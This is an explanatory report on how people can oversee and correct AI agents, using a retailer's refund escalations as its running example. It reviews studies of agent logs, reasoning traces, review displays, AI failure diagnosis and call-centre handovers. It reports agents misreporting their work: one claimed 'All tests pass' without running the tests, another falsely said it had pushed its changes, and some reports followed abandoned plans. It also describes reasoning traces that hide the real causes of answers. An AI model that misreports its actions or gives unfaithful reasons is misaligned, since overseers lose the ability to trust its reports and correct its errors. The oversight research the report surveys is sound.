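The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions, or about one in eleven. A short report has to leave most actions out, so the researchers also asked a language model to list each session's actions from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect list. Reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where a developer later changed the agent's code, so a contact can't treat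 a thin report as a sign that something went wrong. About 0.3% of all actions, or roughly one for every five sessions, were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. A report that covers one action in eleven can easily omit such a command.

Agents had stated a recognisable plan in 2,646 of the sessions, and on average they abandoned 28% of its steps. Developers were no more likely to change the code after an agent had abandoned steps, but doing so did affect the agent's report. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but then read, edit and read again. If its report mentions an edit and a test, the plan contains both in that order, but the log contains only the edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich score such a report as the share that fits the plan minus the share that fits the log, here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means that the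 report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median score was zero, but the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports matched the log when agents followed their plans but tended to resemble the plan when agents abandoned it. The score compares kinds of action and their order, so it does not prove that any particular claim was false, but it suggests that reports are least useful when the agent departed from its plan.

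The researchers also tried to count unsupported claims, but their method failed a check. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, and a researcher judged 99 of the same claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 67% of the 99, and the researcher accepted 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35% unsupported claims, except that the true share is probably higher. The hand-checked sample can't be used to estimate that share either, because they chose the claims to cover every type of verdict.

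One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared server, but the last action in its log was a check of which files had changed. A contact can look for this kind of error by checking whether the log contains an action that could have produced or confirmed each reported result.

All of these sessions involved coding agents, and 83% came from one product, Claude Code. A report on a refund run with six tool calls has much less to omit, but it can still be wrong in the same way, as the grinder case shows.

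### Whether reasoning traces reflect the causes of actions

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working towards an action. It often reads like an explanation, but it explains the action only if the reasons in it are the ones that mattered. Researchers call a trace that meets this condition faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines faithfulness strictly, requiring an explanation to identify every causally important factor and to describe correctly how those factors led to the decision.

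In one common test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes two such experiments, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by a different Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. In the 2025 experiment, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. A customer's threat to post a bad review could sway a refund agent in the same way, and the agent's reasoning could mention only the returns policy.

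Other researchers have looked inside the models. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts how Anthropic traced the computations of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal concepts active during reasoning with those that drove a model's direct answer, and found that some of the concepts that mattered never appeared in the text. A model can also reach the right answer through reasoning that contains invalid steps, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) illustrates with school mathematics problems whose steps a program can check.

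Reasoning traces still have some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. On easier tasks, models sometimes keep reasoning long after settling on an answer. A trace is therefore more informative about a long calculation than about a routine refund, which a current model can probably decide without writing anything down. Most of this evidence comes from single questions with known answers, and some of it from older models. It is less clear whether traces are equally unreliable in long runs with real tools, but nobody should assume they are more reliable there.

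### What the main providers let customers see

A contact may never see the agent's full reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation from November 2026, explains that no setting returns the full text. Current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return no readable reasoning by default. Customers can ask for a summary, but a different model writes it. They also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they cannot read but can send back so that the model can continue its work.

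OpenAI likewise withholds its models' raw reasoning and includes a summary only if the customer asks for one. Some customers must first verify their organisation. Google offers optional summaries of Gemini's "raw thoughts", but the Japanese edition of its guide, *Gemini の思考*, warns that some blocks of reasoning, for example about images, may come without one. Of these four companies, only DeepSeek, which is Chinese, provides the reasoning itself. In its thinking mode, the reasoning arrives in a separate field beside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

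Access to models' reasoning has narrowed over time. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned only a summary. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

If a retailer leaves Anthropic's or OpenAI's default settings unchanged, the field where its contact expects an explanation will be empty. The retailer has to request summaries before a run starts and store them with the other entries. It should label them as summaries so that nobody mistakes the provider's wording for the model's own. Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls. These are easier to follow, but the model writes them for the person watching, so they belong with the agent's reports.

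### What a contact may infer from a reasoning trace

A contact may use a reasoning trace to decide where to look first. In the grinder case, the payment had failed according to the summary, and checking this against the payment system's record exposed the error within a minute. A contact may also take a worrying statement seriously without proof. If a trace contains anything about getting around the €150 limit, the contact should stop the agent and investigate.

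The contact cannot conclude from a trace that an action took place, because only the tool calls and the outside systems record that. They also cannot conclude that the stated reason was the real one, or that something had no influence because the trace does not mention it. That last inference is even weaker when it is drawn from a summary, since the model that wrote the summary may have left out the decisive point.

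Suppose the agent refuses a refund and its reasoning refers to a missing receipt, but the customer suspects that their foreign name was the reason. The trace can't settle this, because Wang and colleagues conclude that judging faithfulness takes causal tests. A retailer has no access to the inside of the model, but it can test the inputs. An engineer runs the stored case 20 times in a test copy of the system, then another 20 times with only the name changed. The repeats are needed because the same model can decide differently from one run to the next. If the agent refuses 15 times with the original name and 4 times with the other, the name almost certainly affects the decision, whatever reason it gave. Similar numbers in both groups would make a large effect unlikely, but 20 runs of each could miss a small one.

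The same caution applies when the contact explains a decision to the person affected. Copying the agent's reasoning into a letter may give that person a false reason. A safer letter states the facts and rules available to the agent, and what the contact found when they examined the case themselves.

### How long to keep the log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. It leaves the exact contents of the log largely open, except for remote biometric identification (recognising faces in a crowd, for example), where it lists specific entries, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. An organisation could therefore keep a log that satisfies Article 12 and still lack the version of the returns policy that its agent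 read.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs that are under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different rule. These duties take effect with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which have been postponed. The user organisation will often have no duty to keep the full reasoning text, because the provider never hands it over in readable form.

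Six months may be too short a time to keep the log. Sellers in the EU are liable for defects that appear within two years of delivery, so a customer can dispute a refused claim long after the retailer has deleted the log. The retailer should keep it until the latest point at which an error is likely to come to light, plus the time it needs to investigate.

The GDPR, however, lets an organisation keep only as much personal data as its purpose requires, and only for as long as that purpose requires. It doesn't set a general maximum number of months. A refund log contains names, addresses, complaints and photographs of people's homes, so keeping everything for two years because it might be useful would be hard to defend.

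The retailer can keep different entries for different lengths of time. It might delete customers' messages and photographs after six months, and keep amounts, tool calls and version numbers under the order number for two years. The entries kept longer are still personal data if someone can connect the order number to a customer, so the retailer should limit access to them too. When a case reaches the contact, the retailer should suspend automatic deletion for every run involved until the case is closed, so that evidence isn't deleted during a slow investigation.

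Companies that run driverless vehicles have had to make similar choices about their remote assistants, who advise a vehicle when it can't resolve a situation. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked the companies how they record this work, and seven replied. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, a truck company, starts recording as soon as an assistant opens the software, and that it links the session to the assistant's user ID.

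May Mobility, a robotaxi company whose reply Markey released together with Interiano's, adds every proposal from an assistant to the vehicle's log. Once the session ends, it does not keep the raw data that was streamed to the assistant. The log alone would therefore show an investigator what the assistant proposed but not what the assistant saw. If an assistant approved a path around a parked van and the car then met a cyclist, the investigator could not tell whether the cyclist had been visible. May Mobility also records the assistants' screens during their shifts, for training and to improve operations, and these recordings supply part of the missing information. They show what was on the screen, but not a camera view that the assistant never opened.

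A refund contact's screen should get the same treatment, or there should at least be a list of the records the contact opened, because the Amsterdam court ruled against Uber partly for lack of such evidence. Tesla's reply describes another way to reconcile evidence with privacy, which is to keep vehicle data encrypted or stripped of identifying details and open it only after a safety-critical event, with the user's consent or where the law requires it. All seven letters are the companies' own descriptions, and none gives a retention period in days or months.

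## Showing the record so that a person finds the error

A person can find an error in a complete log, but not always easily. The log of the coffee grinder refund has 13 entries, whereas a coding agent's run often has 60 or more actions, each with its own result. The contact sees these actions and results through a trace, and the way the trace is arranged affects which errors the contact notices.

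Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested several arrangements in three studies with 12 participants each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser, runs code and handles files.

### Errors that people missed in the standard trace

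Magentic-UI's standard trace contains the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and calculate what a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

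In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items but the basket contained two, and the participant believed the trace. The grinder case has the same structure, with the payment system in place of the basket.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State and could not get the residents' price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent assumed the opposite. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires residents to tick a box, so the assumption seems to have depended on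 each website's layout. A reviewer is unlikely to look for such an assumption unless the display lists it.

Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, and some ignored warning signs. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

### Three alternative displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. The Flowchart shows the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The Citation display is a short text that justifies the answer, with underlined phrases that open the matching screenshots. The Specification lists the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent met, and separately lists the assumptions that affected the answer. For the aquarium, one assumption would be that the family lives outside the state.

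Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also say that they had too little information, and the researchers counted that as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
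| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

These figures are weak evidence for the Specification. Each display came with its own three tasks, so the Specification's may have been easier, and it led the Flowchart on wrong answers by six judgements. Participants also took longest with the Specification. They often felt lost without the sequence of events and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation display. On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those asked which would best help them check an answer ranked it first. Several wanted an overview from which they could open the details.

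### What the final interface changed

The final interface showed the Specification next to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption highlighted the relevant text and screenshot in the trace.

Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

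| Measure | Standard trace | Final interface | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when the participant found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when the participant missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for sample size. Participants found errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and individual times typically differed from the average by about 62 seconds, so the time saved was about two-thirds of the typical spread. The minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The interface therefore had a medium effect on speed, a large effect on misplaced confidence, and a less than small effect on accuracy.

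Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the standard trace and 37 of 48 with the new interface. The published averages imply that they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements were on right answers, none of which participants rejected with the new interface. They also found errors somewhat faster with the new interface, but felt surer about the 11 they missed.

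The sample is so small that the results are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have made people noticeably worse at judging answers or a great deal better. Detecting an effect of 0.18 reliably would take a couple of hundred participants. The interval for speed includes zero, so the time saved may be due to chance, and the interval for misplaced confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. Both intervals compare only 11 to 13 judgements per display and treat them as independent, although the same 12 people made them all. The rise in misplaced confidence is a reason for caution when designing such displays, but it is not an established effect of them.

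Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to it. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, based on the agent's account, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement. A retailer would have to generate the annotations automatically, which could add further mistakes.

### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

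In the second study, six participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process. But sensible steps can still produce a wrong result, such as the wholesaler's duplicate payment. Someone who reads a list of steps mainly checks whether the plan makes sense, but the error is often inside one step or in something the agent never did.

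People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third study, nine participants checked parts such as the arithmetic, where a mistake would be obvious, and several compared the text with the screenshots, but they often missed errors elsewhere. A trace also shows only the path the agent took. One participant said that users could check the sources the agent had used but not the ones it had ignored.

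In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined more closely where such checks fail. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and they corrected the mistake in 28 of 71 cases.

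| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible but different mistake | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the mistake but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the mistake but did not manage to correct it | 4 |
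| The participant corrected the mistake | 28 |

A check is useful if its result would be different if the agent were wrong. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. For the grinder refund, a useful check is to add up all the payments for the order in the payment system. Rereading the agent's report would only confirm that it had refunded €80.

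Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the mistake in place. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they left the mistake and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected it. The seven advanced programmers corrected 57% of the mistakes and the six beginners corrected 17%, although these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing the work matters more than being used to the tool.

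An escalation contact has an advantage over these reviewers because a complaint or an alarm has already suggested that something is wrong. Participants readily found mistakes when an automatic check failed and a comment pointed out the problem. But an alarm may be false or may not identify the error, and the extra care may not last. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with no mistakes in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the second figure as suggestive because it comes from only six people.

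### How developers review agents' work

Professional developers have to review agents' work every day, and they use shortcuts to keep up. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched a run, probably because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. When they stepped in during a run, some found that giving the agent new directions did not correct it. One had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

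The developers found the code hard to review because they had not written it themselves. One spent a long time trying to understand the code just to change something like a font size. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. A contact who tells an agent to redo a batch of refunds has to recheck the whole batch for the same reason.

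As a first shortcut, the developers judged the work by the plan, although Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often depart from their plans. They also accepted code once it passed the tests, which is how the hidden mistakes got through in the programming study. Finally, they skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked odd. This works for errors that look odd, but it would miss the duplicate refund, which was an ordinary payment of the correct amount.

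Finally, the developers trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when the agents agreed. As with two human reviewers, agreement means little if both rely on the same faulty information.

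Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces, though one developer did read and approve every line of code that would go into a larger system. The interviews cannot measure how often each shortcut let an error through, and the agents of mid-2025 were much less capable than today's. Still, a contact with forty cases will skim too, so the payment system's record should come first on the page.

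In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The strategy affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected the ones they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve intervention to the same extent. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. Approving agents' plans may therefore reduce the number of cases that reach an organisation's contact, but the contact will still need help with those that do.

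### Diagnosis by another model

The retailer could have a second model read the failed run and tell the contact what went wrong, though a model can write a convincing explanation that identifies the wrong error. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore scores a diagnosis by trying it out.

They built a simulated online retailer in which agents pay refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and email customers. When an agent fails a task, a diagnosing model reads the whole run. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it must name one step and one replacement action. The test then proceeds as follows:

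1. Restore the simulated retailer to its exact state before that step.
2. Carry out the replacement action.
3. Let the original agent continue on its own, and record whether it completes the task. Do this five times.
4. Repeat the procedure with the agent's original action, and subtract this success rate from the first.

A diagnosis's score is the agent's success rate after the correction minus its success rate when the original action is replayed unchanged. The second rate is subtracted because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any correction. When Canale and Soulis replayed unchanged actions from randomly chosen steps, the agents completed 27.7% of the attempts, so even a useless diagnosis would have looked fairly good without the subtraction. If an agent succeeds in all five attempts after the correction and in one of five without it, the diagnosis scores 100 − 20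 = 80 points.

For the test, Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures, averaging 66 steps, that the agents tended to repeat and seldom overcame after a restart. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63, and the lowest-ranked scored +32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing a model. The Anthropic models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. Every model left the same five failures unrepaired, and some failures may need more than one correction.

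A plausible diagnosis can do harm. In one run, an agent correctly compensated a customer for several late deliveries but left required content out of its email. Nine models replaced the email and scored +60 or +80. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent had succeeded in three of five attempts with its original refund but failed all five with the larger one, so the diagnosis scored −60. A contact who followed this diagnosis would have overpaid the customer and left the email uncorrected.

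A repair can succeed without addressing the original cause. If an agent fails to read the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, a correction at either step can score well. The contact needs to know about step 40 to correct the refund, while the engineer needs to know about step 5 to prevent another wrong refund. The replay also changes a past action, which the contact can't do.

The same model may also diagnose the same run differently on a second attempt. When Canale and Soulis ran GPT-6 Luna twice on all 62 failures, it chose the same step both times in 74% of them.

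They also tested whether models could prevent failures, not only explain them. A model followed a recorded run step by step, saw each irreversible action before it took effect, and could replace one action without knowing whether the run would fail. The researchers mixed in 25 successful runs to count false alarms. Four models did both tasks on the same 62 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 points when explaining failures and +30.6 when preventing them, a gap of 14.5 points, calculated from unrounded scores (95% interval 5 to 23). The other three showed no significant gap.

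GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened too early, and in 40% of the runs it acted before the step it later named as the mistake. In 81% of its interventions, it made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy, when it could have corrected the pending action. The agent still had to decide what to do and could repeat the mistake. A retailer that wants a model to stop errors before they happen should test it on that job, rather than choose it for its explanations of past failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was among the two best supervisors.

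ReplayRCA tested only models, and nobody read the diagnoses, so it is unknown whether contacts who receive one would correct more errors or just feel more certain. The models were also told that each run had failed, so a model given the same instruction for a false alarm may find a mistake where there is none. The retailer could reduce both risks by replaying the proposed correction in a test copy of its systems and showing the contact the results with and without the correction. This is a reasonable use of the method, but no study has tried it with contacts.

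### A case display for the wrong refund

The retailer's contact could see the following page at 11:20 on 1 December, when the checking program sends them the grinder case. Each statement would link to its entry in the log.

| Part of the page | Order 71904: refunds of €160 exceed the price of €80. Payments leave at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The policy allows a full refund within 30 days. The customer paid €80 for one coffee grinder, delivered on 20 November. **Refund €80 once: contradicted by the payment system.** |
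| Assumptions | The agent assumed that its first payment request had failed because no answer came within 30 seconds. Check by the agent: none found. Other possibility: the payment went through and the answer was lost. |
| Evidence | Payment system: payment 3301, €80, at 09:58:10; payment 3302, €80, at 09:58:41. Staff notes: no promise of extra compensation. |
| Changes made | Before the run: no refund. Now: two payments of €80 waiting, one email delivered. Agent's report: "refunded €80 and notified the customer". |
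| Available remedies | Cancel one payment: contact, until 6 p.m. Stop all refunds by the agent: contact, at any time. Correct the cause and search for similar cases: engineer on duty. |

The contact can settle this case from the page alone. Other cases will require the full log, which should be one click away.

The studies support some features of this page better than others, and nobody has tested the page as a whole.

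| Feature | Basis |
|---|---|
| Separate requirements and assumptions | Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies used both and valued them, but found no more errors in the final study |
| Links to the log | Part of the interface that may have saved time; not tested separately |
| "None found" as a separate result from "contradicted" | Participants asked for this distinction, and the final interface included it; not tested separately |
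| Confirmation only from systems outside the agent | Inference from the pizza order and the misleading green ticks |
| Agent's report beside the recorded changes | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the report with the log; they did not test it on users |
| State before and after the run | *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends showing related changes together for review; not tested here |
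| Remedies with deadlines and limits | Inference from what the contact has to do; the displays in the three trace studies had no remedies |

Ordinary software can fill in most of the page, because the payments, prices and deadlines are already in the retailer's systems. The assumptions are harder to fill in, because someone has to recognise that the agent made a choice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring models can find important choices that an agent did not report to its user, and point to the evidence so that a person can check. Until the retailer has tested such a model on its own cases, the page should label the assumptions as suggestions and never present an empty list as proof that the agent made no assumptions.

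The requirement should come from the customer's message and the returns policy, not from the agent's interpretation of them. If the agent mistakes the return of one mug for the return of all four and also writes the requirement, the page will show "refund four mugs" and the payment system will confirm that four mugs were refunded. The contact can see the error only if the page includes the customer's own words.

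## Handing a case from the agent to a person: evidence from call centres

A well-designed page shows the contact what happened to the money, but the contact also has to deal with a customer who may have argued with the agent for ten minutes and may no longer believe anything the retailer writes. How much the contact can still put right depends on when the agent hands over the case and what it passes on. Call centres provide the best evidence on timing because they hand over many cases and record how each one ended.

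### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its Chinese shopping platform. It involved 647 customer-service workers, who answer customers by text message from home and usually have about three chats open at once. Everyone worked without an AI agent for the first two weeks, which gave a baseline. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent, while the other 345 continued without it. The experiment covered 680,676 chats in total.

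The agent handled only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats. It read the customer's order and earlier messages, asked questions and followed the same decision trees as the human workers. A designated worker could watch each of its chats and take over at any time. Two programs also monitored the chats, one for signs of frustration and one for requests beyond the agent's abilities. When either program raised an alarm, the worker took over and finished the chat. The workers handled all their other chats themselves.

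Today's models could probably resolve many of the requests that an agent from 2024 could not, so that agent's failure rate is a poor guide to how often a current one would fail. How customers and workers behave after a failure is less likely to change.

### Results for the two groups of workers

Alibaba assigned workers at random, so differences between the two groups are good evidence of what the agent and its supervision changed. Wang and colleagues compared how long chats took, how customers rated them on a scale of 1 to 5, and how often customers came back about the same problem within seven days.

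| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.2% | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Suitable for the agent | −16.8% | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.412 |
| Not suitable for the agent | −1.8% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.091 |

Figures for repeat contacts are in percentage points, and 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and the average rating was 3.57.

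Customers liked the agent's chats less. Wang and colleagues found no clear increase in repeat contacts on these chats when they analysed the data by day, but they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points when they analysed it by hour. The agent seems to have helped customers it never dealt with, since ratings rose on the chats that people handled from start to finish.

### Results by reason for escalation

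The supervised agent took on 11,507 chats. For 11,069 of them, Wang and colleagues found a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled. They matched the pairs on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, how upset and urgent the customer's first message was, and the worker's past results. A person took over from the agent in 65% of these chats.

| Who took over, and why | Chats | Duration as published | Duration converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
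|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, after an alarm about a request beyond the agent (technical) | 4,879 | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Worker, after an alarm about frustration (emotional) | 954 | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker, before any alarm | 1,362 | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| Nobody | 3,874 | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

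The published differences in duration are differences between logarithms, read as percentages. This reading is accurate for small changes but understates large increases, so an emotional escalation took about 50% longer than a matched chat.

After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, though their cases took longer. The 95% interval for the difference in ratings runs from about −0.18 to +0.17, which rules out a large drop in satisfaction.

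Emotional escalations went worse on every measure, but the fall in ratings is a poor measure of how badly the workers did. Ratings fell almost as much when the AI agent finished alone, and some of those customers may have disliked dealing with an AI. Repeat contacts distinguish the two groups better, since they rose by 6 points after emotional escalations and hardly changed when the agent finished alone.

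Repeat contacts are also stronger evidence than ratings in favour of workers who step in before an alarm. The 0.4-point difference in ratings between these chats and the emotional escalations could be due to chance, because it rests on fewer than 900 rated chats, including the matched ones. The 9-point difference in repeat contacts is too large to be due to chance.

None of these comparisons by escalation reason is randomised, and the matching could use only what was known at the start of a chat. For example, two customers might send equally polite first messages about a missing refund, and one might later become furious because the rules don't allow it. That customer's chat is then counted as an emotional escalation, but it may be matched with the chat of someone who was easily satisfied. The comparison therefore combines the effects of the agent's failure, the late takeover and a harder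 case. It also can't show that the workers did harm, because no frustrated customers stayed with the agent.

### Why workers did less for frustrated customers

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to classify whether each worker showed initiative after taking over, for example by explaining something without being asked or by following up. Its classifications matched those of human judges 95% of the time in a sample of 500 chats.

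| After the takeover | Technical | Before any alarm | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Exchanges between worker and customer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| Average time to reply | 20.0 s | 18.7 s | 21.0 s |
| Worker took the initiative | 58% | 57% | 44% |

Workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions in emotional escalations, but showed about as much empathy as in other escalations. Wang and colleagues interpret this as learned helplessness, in which people give up after learning that their actions make no difference. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to win back an angry customer, so they try less.

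The largest difference in the table, in the worker's share of the chat, is weak evidence for this because that share depends on how long the agent had already been talking. The averages imply roughly three exchanges before a technical takeover and seven before an emotional one, so the share would have fallen even if workers had tried equally hard. The number of exchanges after the takeover barely differs. The drop in initiative from 58% to 44% and the missing message are harder to dismiss.

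But nobody asked the workers what they believed, and other explanations fit the same figures. After seven exchanges with the agent, there may be fewer questions left to ask. Some customers may have wanted something the rules did not allow, leaving the worker no solution to offer. Others may have stopped answering.

Pay could also matter. Alibaba paid workers per chat and multiplied that pay by a quality bonus for ordinary chats, but Wang and colleagues mention no such bonus for the chats that suited the agent. A worker may therefore have earned nothing extra for spending another ten minutes with an angry customer while two other customers waited. But workers did more on technical escalations for the same pay, so pay can explain the difference only if they expected angry customers to take longer or be beyond help. Alibaba could separate the explanations by paying a random half of its workers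 for the time they spend on escalated chats. If those workers' effort with angry customers rose to the level of technical escalations, pay would be the better explanation.

The retailer can avoid the problem without knowing the answer. It should not pay or assess its contact by the number of cases closed, and it should give the contact something to offer an angry customer, such as a small payment within the €250 limit.

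### When the agent should hand over

In the Alibaba data, emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, when customers were already very annoyed, while technical escalations and those that workers started themselves came much earlier. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (hostile), customers' first messages averaged 1.73 in chats that led to emotional escalations, compared with 1.84 in those that led to technical ones. The annoyed customers' frustration therefore grew during the chat, and an earlier takeover might have prevented some of it.

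An agent that hands over everything at the first difficulty would be no use either. The choice at each point is between handing over now and letting the agent try once more. Suppose the contact needs H minutes to resolve the case now, and another failed attempt by the agent adds a loss of D, also expressed in minutes of the contact's time. D includes the customer's anger and any harm that becomes harder to reverse. If the agent's next attempt succeeds with probability p, handing over costs H, while trying again costs (1 − p) × (H + D) on average. Trying again is better only if

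p > D / (H + D).

With H at six minutes and D at a minute and a half, the agent should try again if it has more than a 20% chance of success. If a failure would be as bad as losing 18 minutes, the chance of success must be above 75%. Each failed attempt makes the next one less likely to work and more annoying, so p falls while D rises. For an action that nobody can undo, D is so large that the agent should hand over before acting unless it is almost certain to be right.

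A retailer can rarely measure p and D precisely, but the rule leads to fairly simple triggers. The refund agent should hand over:

- at once, if the customer asks for a person or wants something the agent has no permission to do;
- after the customer has disputed the same answer twice, whether or not they sound angry;
- before any further payment, if the payment system's record does not match the agent's;
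- early enough for the remedy to work.

The last trigger depends on the deadline for the remedy. If the contact usually answers within 20 minutes and needs 10 more to investigate, the agent has to escalate an overpayment by 5:30 p.m. for them to stop it before the 6 p.m. batch. The agent has to escalate one that needs the finance manager's approval four hours earlier, by 1:30 p.m.

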